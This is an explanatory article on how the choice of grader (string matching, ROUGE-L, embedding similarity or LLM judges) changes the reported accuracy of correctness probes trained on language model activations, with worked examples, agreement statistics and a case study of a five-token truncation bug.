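# How the Grading Method Changes a Correctness Probe's Measured Accuracy

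## What a correctness probe measures and where its labels come from

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer to a question is right. Activations are the numbers the model computes between its input and its next word. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. If a very simple classifier can separate right answers from wrong ones using one of those lists alone, then the list contains information about correctness that is easy to extract.

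People build probes partly because they take little computation. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) uses them to flag false claims in long texts, with as little as a hundredth of the computation needed by methods that draw many answers from the model and compare them. Other researchers are more interested in what a working probe implies about the model. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) treats its probe as evidence that a model's internal state can represent a sentence as false even when the model has just produced it.

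The researcher needs a set of answers marked right or wrong. The grader that marks them can be a string-matching rule, a word-overlap score, another language model or a person. The mark it gives is the graded label, which can differ from true correctness, meaning whether the answer is in fact right.

### From a question to a score

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. The model answers a large set of questions. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, asked four models of about seven billion parameters to answer trivia and reading questions in one brief sentence each.
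2. While the model runs, the researcher saves its activations at a chosen layer and a chosen token. Santilli and colleagues took the last token of the answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) instead takes the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so that the probe has to forecast success on a programming task.
3. A grader labels each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, the one that the dataset lists as correct.
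4. The researcher fits a logistic regression on one part of the data. This is a weighted sum of the activations, squeezed into a number between 0 and 1.
5. The researcher runs the fitted probe on answers held out from the fitting and compares its predictions with their labels.

Written out, with $h$ for the saved list of activations, the probe's score is

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

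where the fitting procedure chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{p}$ comes out high for answers labelled 1 and low for answers labelled 0. The language model itself stays frozen throughout.

Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so researchers try many. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a separate probe for each combination of layer and candidate token position. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a model's training data to its behaviour, fits one probe per layer. It keeps the layer that does best on a development set, which is data kept separate from the training and test sets for such choices.

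The grader enters this procedure twice. Its labels in step 4 teach the probe what "correct" means, so any regular mistake of the grader reaches the probe as if it were a fact about correctness. Its labels in step 5 then decide whether the probe did well, and a probe that has picked up the grader's mistakes earns credit for repeating them. (Where a development set picks the layer, graded labels steer that choice as well.)

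The training and test labels often come from the same grader, but they don't have to. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on a large language model's verdicts and another on a word-overlap score, then tested both against eleven sets of labels. Han and colleagues trained on claims that an automatic checker had verified by web search and tested on claims that a different checker had verified against Wikipedia.

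When a paper reports that a probe is "85% accurate", the probe's prediction matched the grader's label on 85% of held-out answers. The probe may have matched the truth more or less often than that, depending on which answers the grader mislabeled.

### How probes came to need a grader

Early truthfulness probes mostly avoided the problem by using sentences whose truth was settled beforehand. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For five topics, they filled in sentence templates from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false versions with values from other rows. For the sixth, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the statements, two people checked them, and Azaria and Mitchell discarded 48 that either checker questioned. They then fed the statements to two models, trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics, and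 tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for the other. Later researchers replaced the network with linear classifiers and began to describe a "truth direction" in the activations. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones.

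A second, slightly older line of work takes its labels from the model's own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers from the model for each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and used the share of correct answers as the target. They graded the answers by string comparison. This only works if the answers look like the reference answers, so they put ten worked examples in each prompt to keep the model to that format. They also retrained the whole model along with the added classifier, so P(IK) was not yet a probe in the narrow sense. Santilli and colleagues describe a version that freezes the model and fits only a logistic regression.

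Azaria and Mitchell also needed a grader for sentences the model generated itself. They had no table showing which of the 245 sentences were true, so three people labelled them with the help of web searches. The judges agreed on almost 98% of labels, but all three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, and Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

Some probe studies don't need to grade free text. In multiple-choice tasks, the label comes from the answer key, as in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which trains a probe to predict whether each option is correct. For code, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable* uses unit tests, small programs that check whether the model's code behaves as it should. But most questions people ask language models are answered in sentences, and for those the researcher has to choose one of the types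 of grader described below.

### The families of grader

The strictest grading method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text equals a reference answer after some tidying. *SQuAD* (2016), the reading-comprehension dataset that made the measure standard, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and accepts a match with any of several reference answers. Even human answers reached only 77.0% exact match when *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against those of others. The mismatches were mostly due to inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

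Substring match is looser. It accepts an answer if a reference answer appears anywhere inside it.

Overlap metrics give partial credit. ROUGE-L comes from a package, *ROUGE* (2004), that was built for comparing automatic summaries with summaries by people. It finds the longest sequence of words that answer and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call the length of that sequence $LCS$. Then

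$$\text{precision} = \frac{LCS}{\text{words in answer}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{LCS}{\text{words in reference}},$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

SQuAD F1 uses the same three formulas but ignores word order. It counts the words the two texts share, again after dropping articles and punctuation, and takes the highest score over the available reference answers.

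These scores run from 0 to 1, but a logistic regression is trained on yes-or-no labels, so the researcher sets a threshold and labels every answer that scores at or above it correct. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference answer is "Canberra", and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." One of the model's six words matches the reference, so ROUGE-L precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/7.

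| Grader | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no match | incorrect |
| Substring match | match | correct |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.29 | incorrect |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.29 | correct |
| SQuAD F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.33 | correct |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 1.00 | correct |

The answer is clearly right, but it is marked wrong in two of the six rows. Santilli and colleagues give a historical reason for such errors. The overlap metrics date from a time when systems were trained on a dataset's own answers and so produced text in the same form as the references, whereas a chat model answers in full sentences.

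Embedding similarity is meant to recognize answers that match the reference in meaning but not in wording. A second, smaller model turns the answer and the reference into lists of numbers (embeddings), and the grader takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 when the texts are close in meaning. This method also needs a threshold. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these methods. It accepts an answer that contains a reference answer, and otherwise accepts it if the cosine is at least 0.72, a value chosen on a validation subset. BERTScore, a related method, matches the texts token by token.

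An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. It usually receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and outputs yes or no, so no threshold is needed. Santilli and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct this way to grade models about a tenth its size. AlignScore, a related grader, is a smaller model trained specifically to score whether one text agrees with another.

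Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge or on outside sources. Azaria and Mitchell asked GPT-4 only to mark each of their 245 sentences true or false, and it agreed with the human majority on 84.4%. Salehmohamed and colleagues show their judge, Mistral-7B, the passage the question is about and ask whether the passage supports the answer. They use its verdict as the main training label for their probes and acknowledge that neither this label nor their similarity-based one is a human gold standard. Han and colleagues use a checker that looks for supporting documents, and they treat its verdicts "as an oracle".

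Santilli and colleagues list the grading methods used in recent work on uncertainty estimation, the field that compares probes with other ways of guessing when a model is wrong. ROUGE-L F1 appears most often in their list. They report that Kuhn and colleagues (2023), Duan and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2024) all used it with a threshold of 0.5, while Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) and Aichberger and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used SQuAD F1 with a threshold of 0.3 and also an LLM judge. Chen and colleagues also used embedding similarity with a threshold of 0.9, and Vashurin and colleagues (2025) used AlignScore with a threshold of 0.5.

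In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the same model's success rate differs by up to 24 percentage points depending on whether an LLM judge or exact match grades the answers. Graders also make mistakes on very short answers and on answers cut off by a token limit. For example, in the experiments for *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), an unintended five-token limit cut passages off mid-sentence.

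### Measuring the grader and measuring the probe

A grader's own error rates need names. Take 1,000 answers, of which 500 are truly correct, and a fairly good grader.

| | Graded correct | Graded incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Truly incorrect | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 525 | 475 | 1,000 |

Reading along the rows gives sensitivity, the share of truly correct answers that the grader marks correct (475/500 = 0.95), and specificity, the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect (450/500 = 0.90). Reading down the columns gives the predictive values. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of answers graded correct that really are correct: 475/525, or 0.905. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the share of answers graded incorrect that really are incorrect: 450/475, or 0.947. (Readers who open the appendix of Santilli and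 colleagues should know that it calls these two numbers TPR and TNR, names that most textbooks give to sensitivity and specificity.)

The column figures depend on how hard the questions are. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are truly correct, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity marks 95 right answers and 90 wrong ones as correct, and PPV drops to 0.51. Almost half of the "correct" examples a probe would learn from are then wrong answers.

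Accuracy is the share of cases in which two labels agree. The grader in the table has an accuracy of 0.925 against the truth. A probe's reported accuracy is its agreement with the grader, so a probe that predicted true correctness perfectly would score 92.5% on these answers and appear to be wrong 75 times.

Computing a probe's accuracy also requires choosing a cut-off on its score, usually 0.5, and a badly placed cut-off can make a decent probe look inaccurate. On the 245 model-written sentences, Azaria and Mitchell's probe at the 28th layer was right only 64% of the time because it called most sentences true. When they used 30% of the sentences to set a new cut-off, about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

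AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the probe scores a random correct answer higher than a random incorrect one. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 28th-layer probe that had 64% accuracy had an AUROC of 0.76.

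An AUROC of 0.5, the level of random guessing, can be too low a baseline for judging a probe. The code probe reaches a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the data, but predicting correctness from prompt length alone gives 0.657.

Using AUROC does nothing to remove the grader, because something still has to say which answers count as correct. Write $s$ for the probe's score, $y$ for true correctness and $\hat{y}$ for the graded label. The quantity of interest and the quantity that a study can compute are

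$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0),$$

$$\widehat{\text{AUROC}} = P(s_i > s_j \mid \hat{y}_i = 1,\ \hat{y}_j = 0).$$

Santilli and colleagues write the same two formulas with the inequality reversed, because their scores measure uncertainty, so a low score marks a likely correct answer. With the grader in the table, about one in ten of the answers that the second formula treats as correct are actually wrong, and about one in twenty of those it treats as incorrect are actually right.

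## How graders mislabel short, long and cut-off answers

A grader's mistakes usually cluster on answers of a particular length or form, and different graders err in different directions. ROUGE-L tends to mark long correct answers as wrong, while substring matching tends to mark long wrong answers as correct. An LLM judge can make either mistake, depending largely on its instructions.

### Word overlap and string matching

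The formula for ROUGE-L F1 simplifies. With $n$ words in the answer and $r$ words in the reference answer,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot LCS}{n + r}.$$

Each extra word in the answer increases the denominator, but the numerator increases only if that word matches the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, "The capital is Paris" scores 2/5 (0.4), and "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7 (0.286), like the Canberra sentence earlier. The last answer therefore fails a threshold of 0.3. With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes at 0.3 only if it has at most five words, and at 0.5 only if it has at most three.

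Longer references allow somewhat longer answers. An answer that contains the whole reference passes at 0.3 only if it is less than about 5.7 times as long, so a 100-word answer needs a reference of at least 18 words. But references in trivia datasets are mostly names, dates and numbers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-examines methods for detecting false answers, found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. In one of its examples, the reference for when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813". The model replies with a twelve-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends with the right year, and it scores 2/13, or 0.15.

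Such failures can make up most of a dataset. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral-7B, an open model, answered 3,610 real Google queries with only an instruction to be brief. ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of the answers correct, and an LLM judge marked 39.0% correct. When the prompt also included five examples of short answers, the ROUGE-L figure rose to 20.9% while the judge's fell to 35.8%. Most of the apparent improvement under ROUGE-L therefore came from the form of the answers.

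The metric also passes wrong answers, mainly short ones in which a single word makes the answer right or wrong. "12 June 1945" shares two of its three words with the reference "12 June 1944" and scores 0.667. "June 12, 1944" is right but also scores 0.667 because its words are in a different order, so no threshold can separate the two. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a real case in which a model answered "23 episodes" and the reference was "24 episodes", which scores 0.5. The same paper describes a question asking for one thing that a topographic map shows. The model answered "Elevation", the reference was "Relief", and the score is 0.

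Substring matching handles full sentences well, because extra words cost nothing. Its weakness is that it ignores what those words say.

| Reference | Answer | Right? | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Lyon, Marseille or Paris | no | incorrect | correct | 0.40, correct |
| Paris | It is not Paris | no | incorrect | correct | 0.40, correct |
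| 12 June 1944 | 12 June 1945 | no | incorrect | incorrect | 0.67, correct |
| 12 June 1944 | June 12, 1944 | yes | incorrect | incorrect | 0.67, correct |

A grader that searches for the reference anywhere in an answer accepts a list of candidates that includes it, and also an answer that mentions it only to reject it. Longer answers are more likely to contain the reference somewhere. Very short references also match by accident. A search for "23" succeeds on "1923", and a case-insensitive search for "Iran" succeeds on "Tirana". Matching only whole words would prevent these accidents, but the grader would still accept lists that include the reference and answers that reject it.

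### What LLM judges get wrong

An LLM judge can easily find "Paris" in a sentence and recognize that "not Paris" is a different answer. Its errors are harder to predict because they don't follow a formula.

Graders may mislabel answers that contain very little text. Abeyratne, Wiratunga and colleagues (2026), in *AlignLLM*, tested a judge made of three models of about seven billion parameters each. Each model generates a likely question from the answer alone, then answers that question. The score is high if the generated questions and answers resemble the originals. On 600 correct reference answers from *SQuAD*, one-word answers averaged 0.61, medium-length answers 0.74 and the longest 0.77. The researchers then replaced varying shares of the one-word answers with wrong ones of the same type, such as a different number or name. The average score hardly changed as the share of correct answers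 went from 0% to 100%. It tracked correctness somewhat better when another model had first added about ten words to each answer.

This method is especially prone to the problem because nobody could recover the question from "1813" alone. Most judges see the question and a reference answer, which can lead them to make the opposite mistake. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B, the model that Santilli and colleagues used as a judge, science questions with reference answers and a rubric, and had it grade students' short answers. When they replaced the students' answers with fixed strings such as the word "solution", the judge rejected over 90% of them. In some of the cases it accepted, it had reconstructed a proper justification from the reference answer and attributed it to the student.

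Few studies measure a judge's accuracy by answer length. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) checked its judge on 500 individual facts and found it correct on 92% of the facts from short answers and 94% of the facts from long answers. If about half the facts came from each group, this two-point gap is within sampling error. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may mark excessively long wrong answers as correct.

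When Deng and colleagues had their judge sort answers into five categories, its most common error was confusing "partially correct" with "correct", and it was generally more lenient than the human graders. A probe's training labels usually have only two categories, so every partial answer has to be labeled correct or incorrect, and the wording of the judge's prompt largely determines which.

Grading rules differ on answers that are only partly correct. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) instructs GPT-4o to mark an answer correct if any part of it agrees with the reference, and to accept a verbose answer that eventually reaches the right one. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimation, has a stricter rule for questions with several right answers: the model doesn't have to name them all, but everything it names must be correct.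 Asked for members of the Beatles, "John Lennon and Paul McCartney" would pass and "John Lennon and Mick Jagger" would fail, whereas a rule that accepts any correct part could pass both. Each judge agreed closely with human graders, but the humans applied the same rule as the judge, so their agreement can't show which rule is better.

A grading method also needs a rule for refusals. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* sorts answers into "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", and the study counts refusals as incorrect. Given five example answers but not the accompanying passages, Llama-3.1-8B refused 924 of 4,150 *SQuAD* questions. The judge marked 18.3% of all the model's answers correct, so refusals make up more than a quarter of the "incorrect" class. A probe trained on those labels could do fairly well by recognising "I don't have enough information", which has little to do with telling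 a true statement from a false one. The grading template for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, has a separate "not attempted" class, which lets researchers leave refusals out.

A judge that can't rely on a reference may grade an answer by how expert it sounds. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* used a judge to grade answers to MedQA, multiple-choice medical questions with known correct letters. For the two largest models, the judge passed 5.9 and 5.5 percentage points more answers than exact match did. The paper attributes this to answers that end in the wrong letter after confident, well-organised medical prose, and to the judge lacking the medical knowledge to notice. For the two smallest models, the judge passed fewer answers than exact match did, so a single correction for leniency would not fix its labels.

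Spelling and punctuation can also change a verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. Each judge decided whether the response pointed to the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added spelling errors or slang, or removed punctuation, and asked the same judge again. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed at the noise level they consider closest to real user text, where each word has a 30% chance of a typo.

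| Change to the text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost punctuation | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Typos | 10.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Informal spelling | 10.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Colloquial particles | 12.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Typos, informal spelling and lost punctuation together | 12.3 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The weaker judges' changes went mostly in one direction. With typos, Llama-3.1-8B switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and the other way twice. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to conclude "neither", while a readable fragment is enough to make it pick a person.

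These rates measure how stable the verdicts are, not how accurate, because a changed verdict could be a correction. They also concern social bias, so they can't be applied directly to verdicts on correctness. The closest evidence on correctness comes from Deng and colleagues, who altered students' answers and found that typos, scanning errors and irrelevant extra words all lowered their judge's accuracy. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it most, but some of the automatic replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a different verdict was reasonable in those cases.

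### Answers that stop too early

A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-answer marker or reaches a token limit set by the researcher. A limit that suits one dataset can be far too low for another. *DiffAdapt* (2025) found that the longest responses from Qwen3-4B, a small model, were about 1,500 tokens on school mathematics problems and about 18,000 on competition problems. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* allowed 256 tokens per answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which cut off 65% of the answers, and 512 on MedQA, which cut off 57%.

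How a grader handles an unfinished answer depends on how far the model got. The reference answer is "Paris" in the first three rows below and option "B" in the last.

| What happened | Text that remains | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut before the key word | The capital of France is | incorrect | incorrect | 0, incorrect | incorrect, unless it fills the gap from the reference |
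| Cut after the key word | The capital of France is Paris, which lies on | incorrect | correct | 0.20, incorrect | depends on whether the prompt demands completeness |
| Hidden reasoning used up the limit | (nothing) | incorrect | incorrect | 0, incorrect | incorrect, or a default set in the code |
| Parser finds no answer | The second option is right. | incorrect or left out | incorrect | 0, incorrect | usually correct |

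When an answer is cut off before the key word, "missing" is a more accurate label than "incorrect". "Incorrect" fairly describes the text, but the model might have been about to write "Paris" or "Lyon", so a researcher can't use the label to learn whether the activations encode the right answer.

An answer can be cut off after it has already given the right letter. This must have happened often in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*. Although 65% of the MMLU answers hit the length limit, the parser, the small program that looks for the chosen letter, failed on only 5.4% to 12.4% of all MMLU answers, depending on the model, so most of the unfinished answers contained a letter it could read. The LLM judge frequently gave such answers less than full marks even when the letter was right. This followed its rubric, which reserved the top mark for answers that were "correct and complete".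 Truncation therefore probably explains part of the gap on MMLU, where the judge passed 10.9 to 23.8 percentage points fewer answers than exact match.

When judges score correctness and completeness separately, they can give cut-off answers nearly the same correctness scores as complete ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) had five judges rate the output of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Among 400 responses from two versions of one small model, 35 were cut off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average correctness scores for these were at most 0.056 lower than for the complete responses, and one judge's scores were almost identical (0.936 against 0.935). Most of the judges clearly marked the cut-off responses down on other criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, gave the complete responses 0.955 for following instructions and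 the cut-off ones 0.271. But GPT-6.1 Sol rated the cut-off responses as slightly more complete than the others, 0.807 against 0.781.

No expert has graded these responses, and what the coach did write could be correct, so the high correctness scores may be deserved. The completeness score is harder to justify, but with 35 responses the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

Models that reason before they answer can run out of tokens before writing an answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* passes only the model's final summary to the judge, and a response that stops in mid-reasoning has no summary. String matchers label the resulting blank incorrect, but other software may not. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model solved problems and another reviewed the solutions. In an initial run, a provider's rate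 limit left the reviews empty on 29% of problems, and the program counted each empty review as "accept". Grading code with the same default would turn every missing verdict into a "correct" label.

Parsers also introduce errors. The grader in that study looks for a line that starts with "ANSWER:" and, if there is none, takes the last number in the response. This is reasonable for a finished solution, but the last number in a cut-off one may come from the middle of the calculation. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* instead leaves unreadable answers out of its exact-match figures. This excludes 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU answers and 5.4% of the largest model's, so the models' accuracy figures cover different sets of questions.

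The cut can also fall on the judge's side. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found judges less accurate when the material was too long for them to read at once and had to be shortened. (Longer examples may simply be harder to judge as well.)

A probe that reads the last token of the answer, as Santilli and colleagues' does, can use truncation as a shortcut. A finished answer usually ends with a full stop or an end marker, while a cut-off answer ends mid-phrase, on a word like "on" or "which". Activations at a token carry a lot of information about that token, so a logistic regression should easily tell the two kinds of ending apart. If the grader marks cut-off answers incorrect, the probe can score well by detecting truncation.

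Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers are graded correct and that the only cut-off answers are 300 of the 500 graded incorrect. A probe that detected only the cut would reach an AUROC of 0.80, counting ties as half. This is a prediction from how such probes are built, not an experimental result, but it fits Santilli and colleagues' argument that any bias shared by grader and detector distorts AUROC in a consistent direction. A probe that reads the last token of the prompt can't detect the cut, though it may pick up signs that a question calls for a long answer.

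### A false finding from a five-token limit

Serkan Ballı's *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* gives the most detailed account of how truncation can affect a study. It traces an experiment's main result to a fault in the experiment's code. The experiment concerned LLM judges, not probes, and the evidence is one author's audit of one pipeline. But probe studies also collect generated text, label it automatically and analyse the totals, so they can have the same kind of fault.

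Ballı measured the biases of three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, as judges in Turkish and English. For each Turkish item, another model, called the producer, read a Wikipedia passage and wrote one answer faithful to it and one that contradicted it. A judge then had to pick the faithful answer. The English items came from HaluEval, a public benchmark.

A judge only needs to write "A" or "B", so the code limited its output to five tokens. The same function, with the same limit, also requested the Turkish answers from DeepSeek, the first producer, so those answers were cut off after about two words.

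The statistics did not reveal this. GLM's selection accuracy was about 0.64 on the Turkish items and 0.96 on the English ones. On the Turkish items, Gemini scored 0.99 and DeepSeek 0.85, and this order matched Ballı's measurements of the judges' competence in Turkish. The problem had already appeared in a first run of 50 items, where GLM scored 0.54. With 500 items, the 95% confidence interval was 0.60 to 0.68. Ballı also found a plausible cause in technical reports, which suggested that the GLM models had been trained on relatively little text in languages other than Chinese and English.

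Ballı next had Gemini write a second set of Turkish items, to check whether the problem came from Turkish or from the producer. GLM scored 0.61 on 200 of DeepSeek's items and 1.00 on Gemini's. But requests to Gemini went through separate code that had no five-token limit, so changing the producer also removed the fault. Ballı treated the gap in scores as a controlled demonstration that GLM had difficulty with DeepSeek's false answers in particular, and made it the central finding. Ballı noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but reasoned that very short texts would be hardest for the judge that was weakest in Turkish.

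Ballı found that the explanation was wrong after reading about twenty of DeepSeek's items. Of the supposedly false answers, 81.0% began with a conversational opening such as "Tabii ki" ("of course") and broke off before making any claim. Another 12.2% were identical to the faithful answer, so the judge had no right choice. The remaining 6.8% were other fragments.

Ballı raised the generation limit to 300 tokens and reran DeepSeek. This time, 98.8% of the false answers were usable, with an average length of 20 words, and GLM's selection accuracy on them was 1.00. DeepSeek's apparent weakness in judging its own answers (a factual accuracy of 0.88) also disappeared.

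Ballı changed the prompt as well as the limit, telling the producer to leave out openings like "of course", so the repair doesn't isolate the effect of truncation. The corrected figure for GLM is based on 80 items. The paper defines its "selection" measure as how often a judge makes the same choice whether the options are labelled A and B or 1 and 2. This measures consistency, but the paper reports the results as accuracy. It also gives GLM's factual accuracy on the faulty items as 0.845 in one place and 0.642 in another. These inconsistencies make the size of the original gap hard to interpret. The conclusion that the gap was an artefact is better supported, because none of the original false answers was usable.

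The fault had a different effect on another of Ballı's measurements, which was how often judges preferred a faithful answer with a Markdown bullet in front to the same answer in plain text. With answers of one or two words, DeepSeek chose the bullet 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish, so it preferred plain text in both languages. With Turkish answers of 16 words or more, it chose the bullet 81% of the time. GLM consistently preferred the bullet, but its rate dropped from about 90% on very short answers to 65% on long ones. Gemini almost never chose the bullet at any length.

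So DeepSeek and GLM did respond to formatting, but the faulty data gave the wrong strength for GLM's preference and the wrong direction for DeepSeek's. Formatting preferences in that data also looked much the same in Turkish and English, but the faithful answers in both sets were only about two words long. The token limit had cut the Turkish answers short, and HaluEval's correct answers in English are that short to begin with. Ballı attributes the change in preference to length, but the long answers came from Gemini and the short ones from DeepSeek and HaluEval, so differences in writing style could explain some of the change.

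## How closely graders agree with people and with each other

Reading individual answers, as Ballı did, shows what kinds of mistakes a grader makes. To learn how common those mistakes are, researchers have people label a sample of answers and count how often the grader's labels match. They also compare graders with each other, which takes less work but often doesn't show which grader is right.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

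Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same label. Some of it comes from chance. Two graders who each accepted half of the answers at random would still agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of answers each grader marks correct. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

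Suppose a person and an LLM judge label 1,000 answers from a model that is right about half the time.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 475 | 10 | 485 |
| Person: incorrect | 90 | 425 | 515 |
| Total | 565 | 435 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.485 × 0.565 + 0.515 × 0.435, or 0.498, so kappa is 0.402/0.502, or 0.80.

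Now suppose the questions are much harder.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Person: incorrect | 50 | 880 | 930 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is again 0.90, but chance agreement is now 0.870, so kappa is 0.030/0.130, or 0.23. The person rejects 50 of the 70 answers that the judge accepts. A grader that marked every answer incorrect would have a raw agreement of 0.93 with the person and a kappa of 0.

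Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are right. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 has a kappa of 0.85 against the truth if half of the answers are right, and 0.62 if a tenth are. So a lower kappa on a harder dataset doesn't necessarily mean that the grader is worse at grading those answers.

You also can't tell from kappa which grader is more lenient. In the first table it is the judge, which accepts 90 answers that the person rejects and rejects only 10 that the person accepts. The table below keeps the 900 agreements but splits the 100 disagreements differently.

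| Judge accepts, person rejects | Judge rejects, person accepts | Kappa | Answers graded correct that the person rejects | Answers graded incorrect that the person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.80 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.80 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.80 | 2.1% | 17.5% |

A probe trained on the lenient judge's labels learns from a "correct" class in which about one answer in six is wrong. With the strict judge, the mislabeled answers are in the "incorrect" class. The lenient judge's labels also put the model's accuracy at 56.5%, compared with 48.5% from the person's labels. The judge in the middle row matches the person's figure exactly, although it mislabels just as many answers.

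### Two studies with human raters

Santilli and colleagues had fluent English speakers on a crowdsourcing platform check 450 answers. Each answer received four labels. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers in full sentences, 150 for each of three question sets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA and NQ-Open (the Google queries described earlier). The table gives the range of kappas between each grader and the four sets of human labels. The top row compares the human sets with each other.

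| Grader | All 450 | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.83–0.86 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.60–0.85 | 0.80–0.85 |
| LLM judge | 0.80–0.85 | 0.68–0.84 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.75–0.80 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.59–0.90 | 0.77–0.88 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.65–0.79 | 0.67–0.77 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.48–0.55 |
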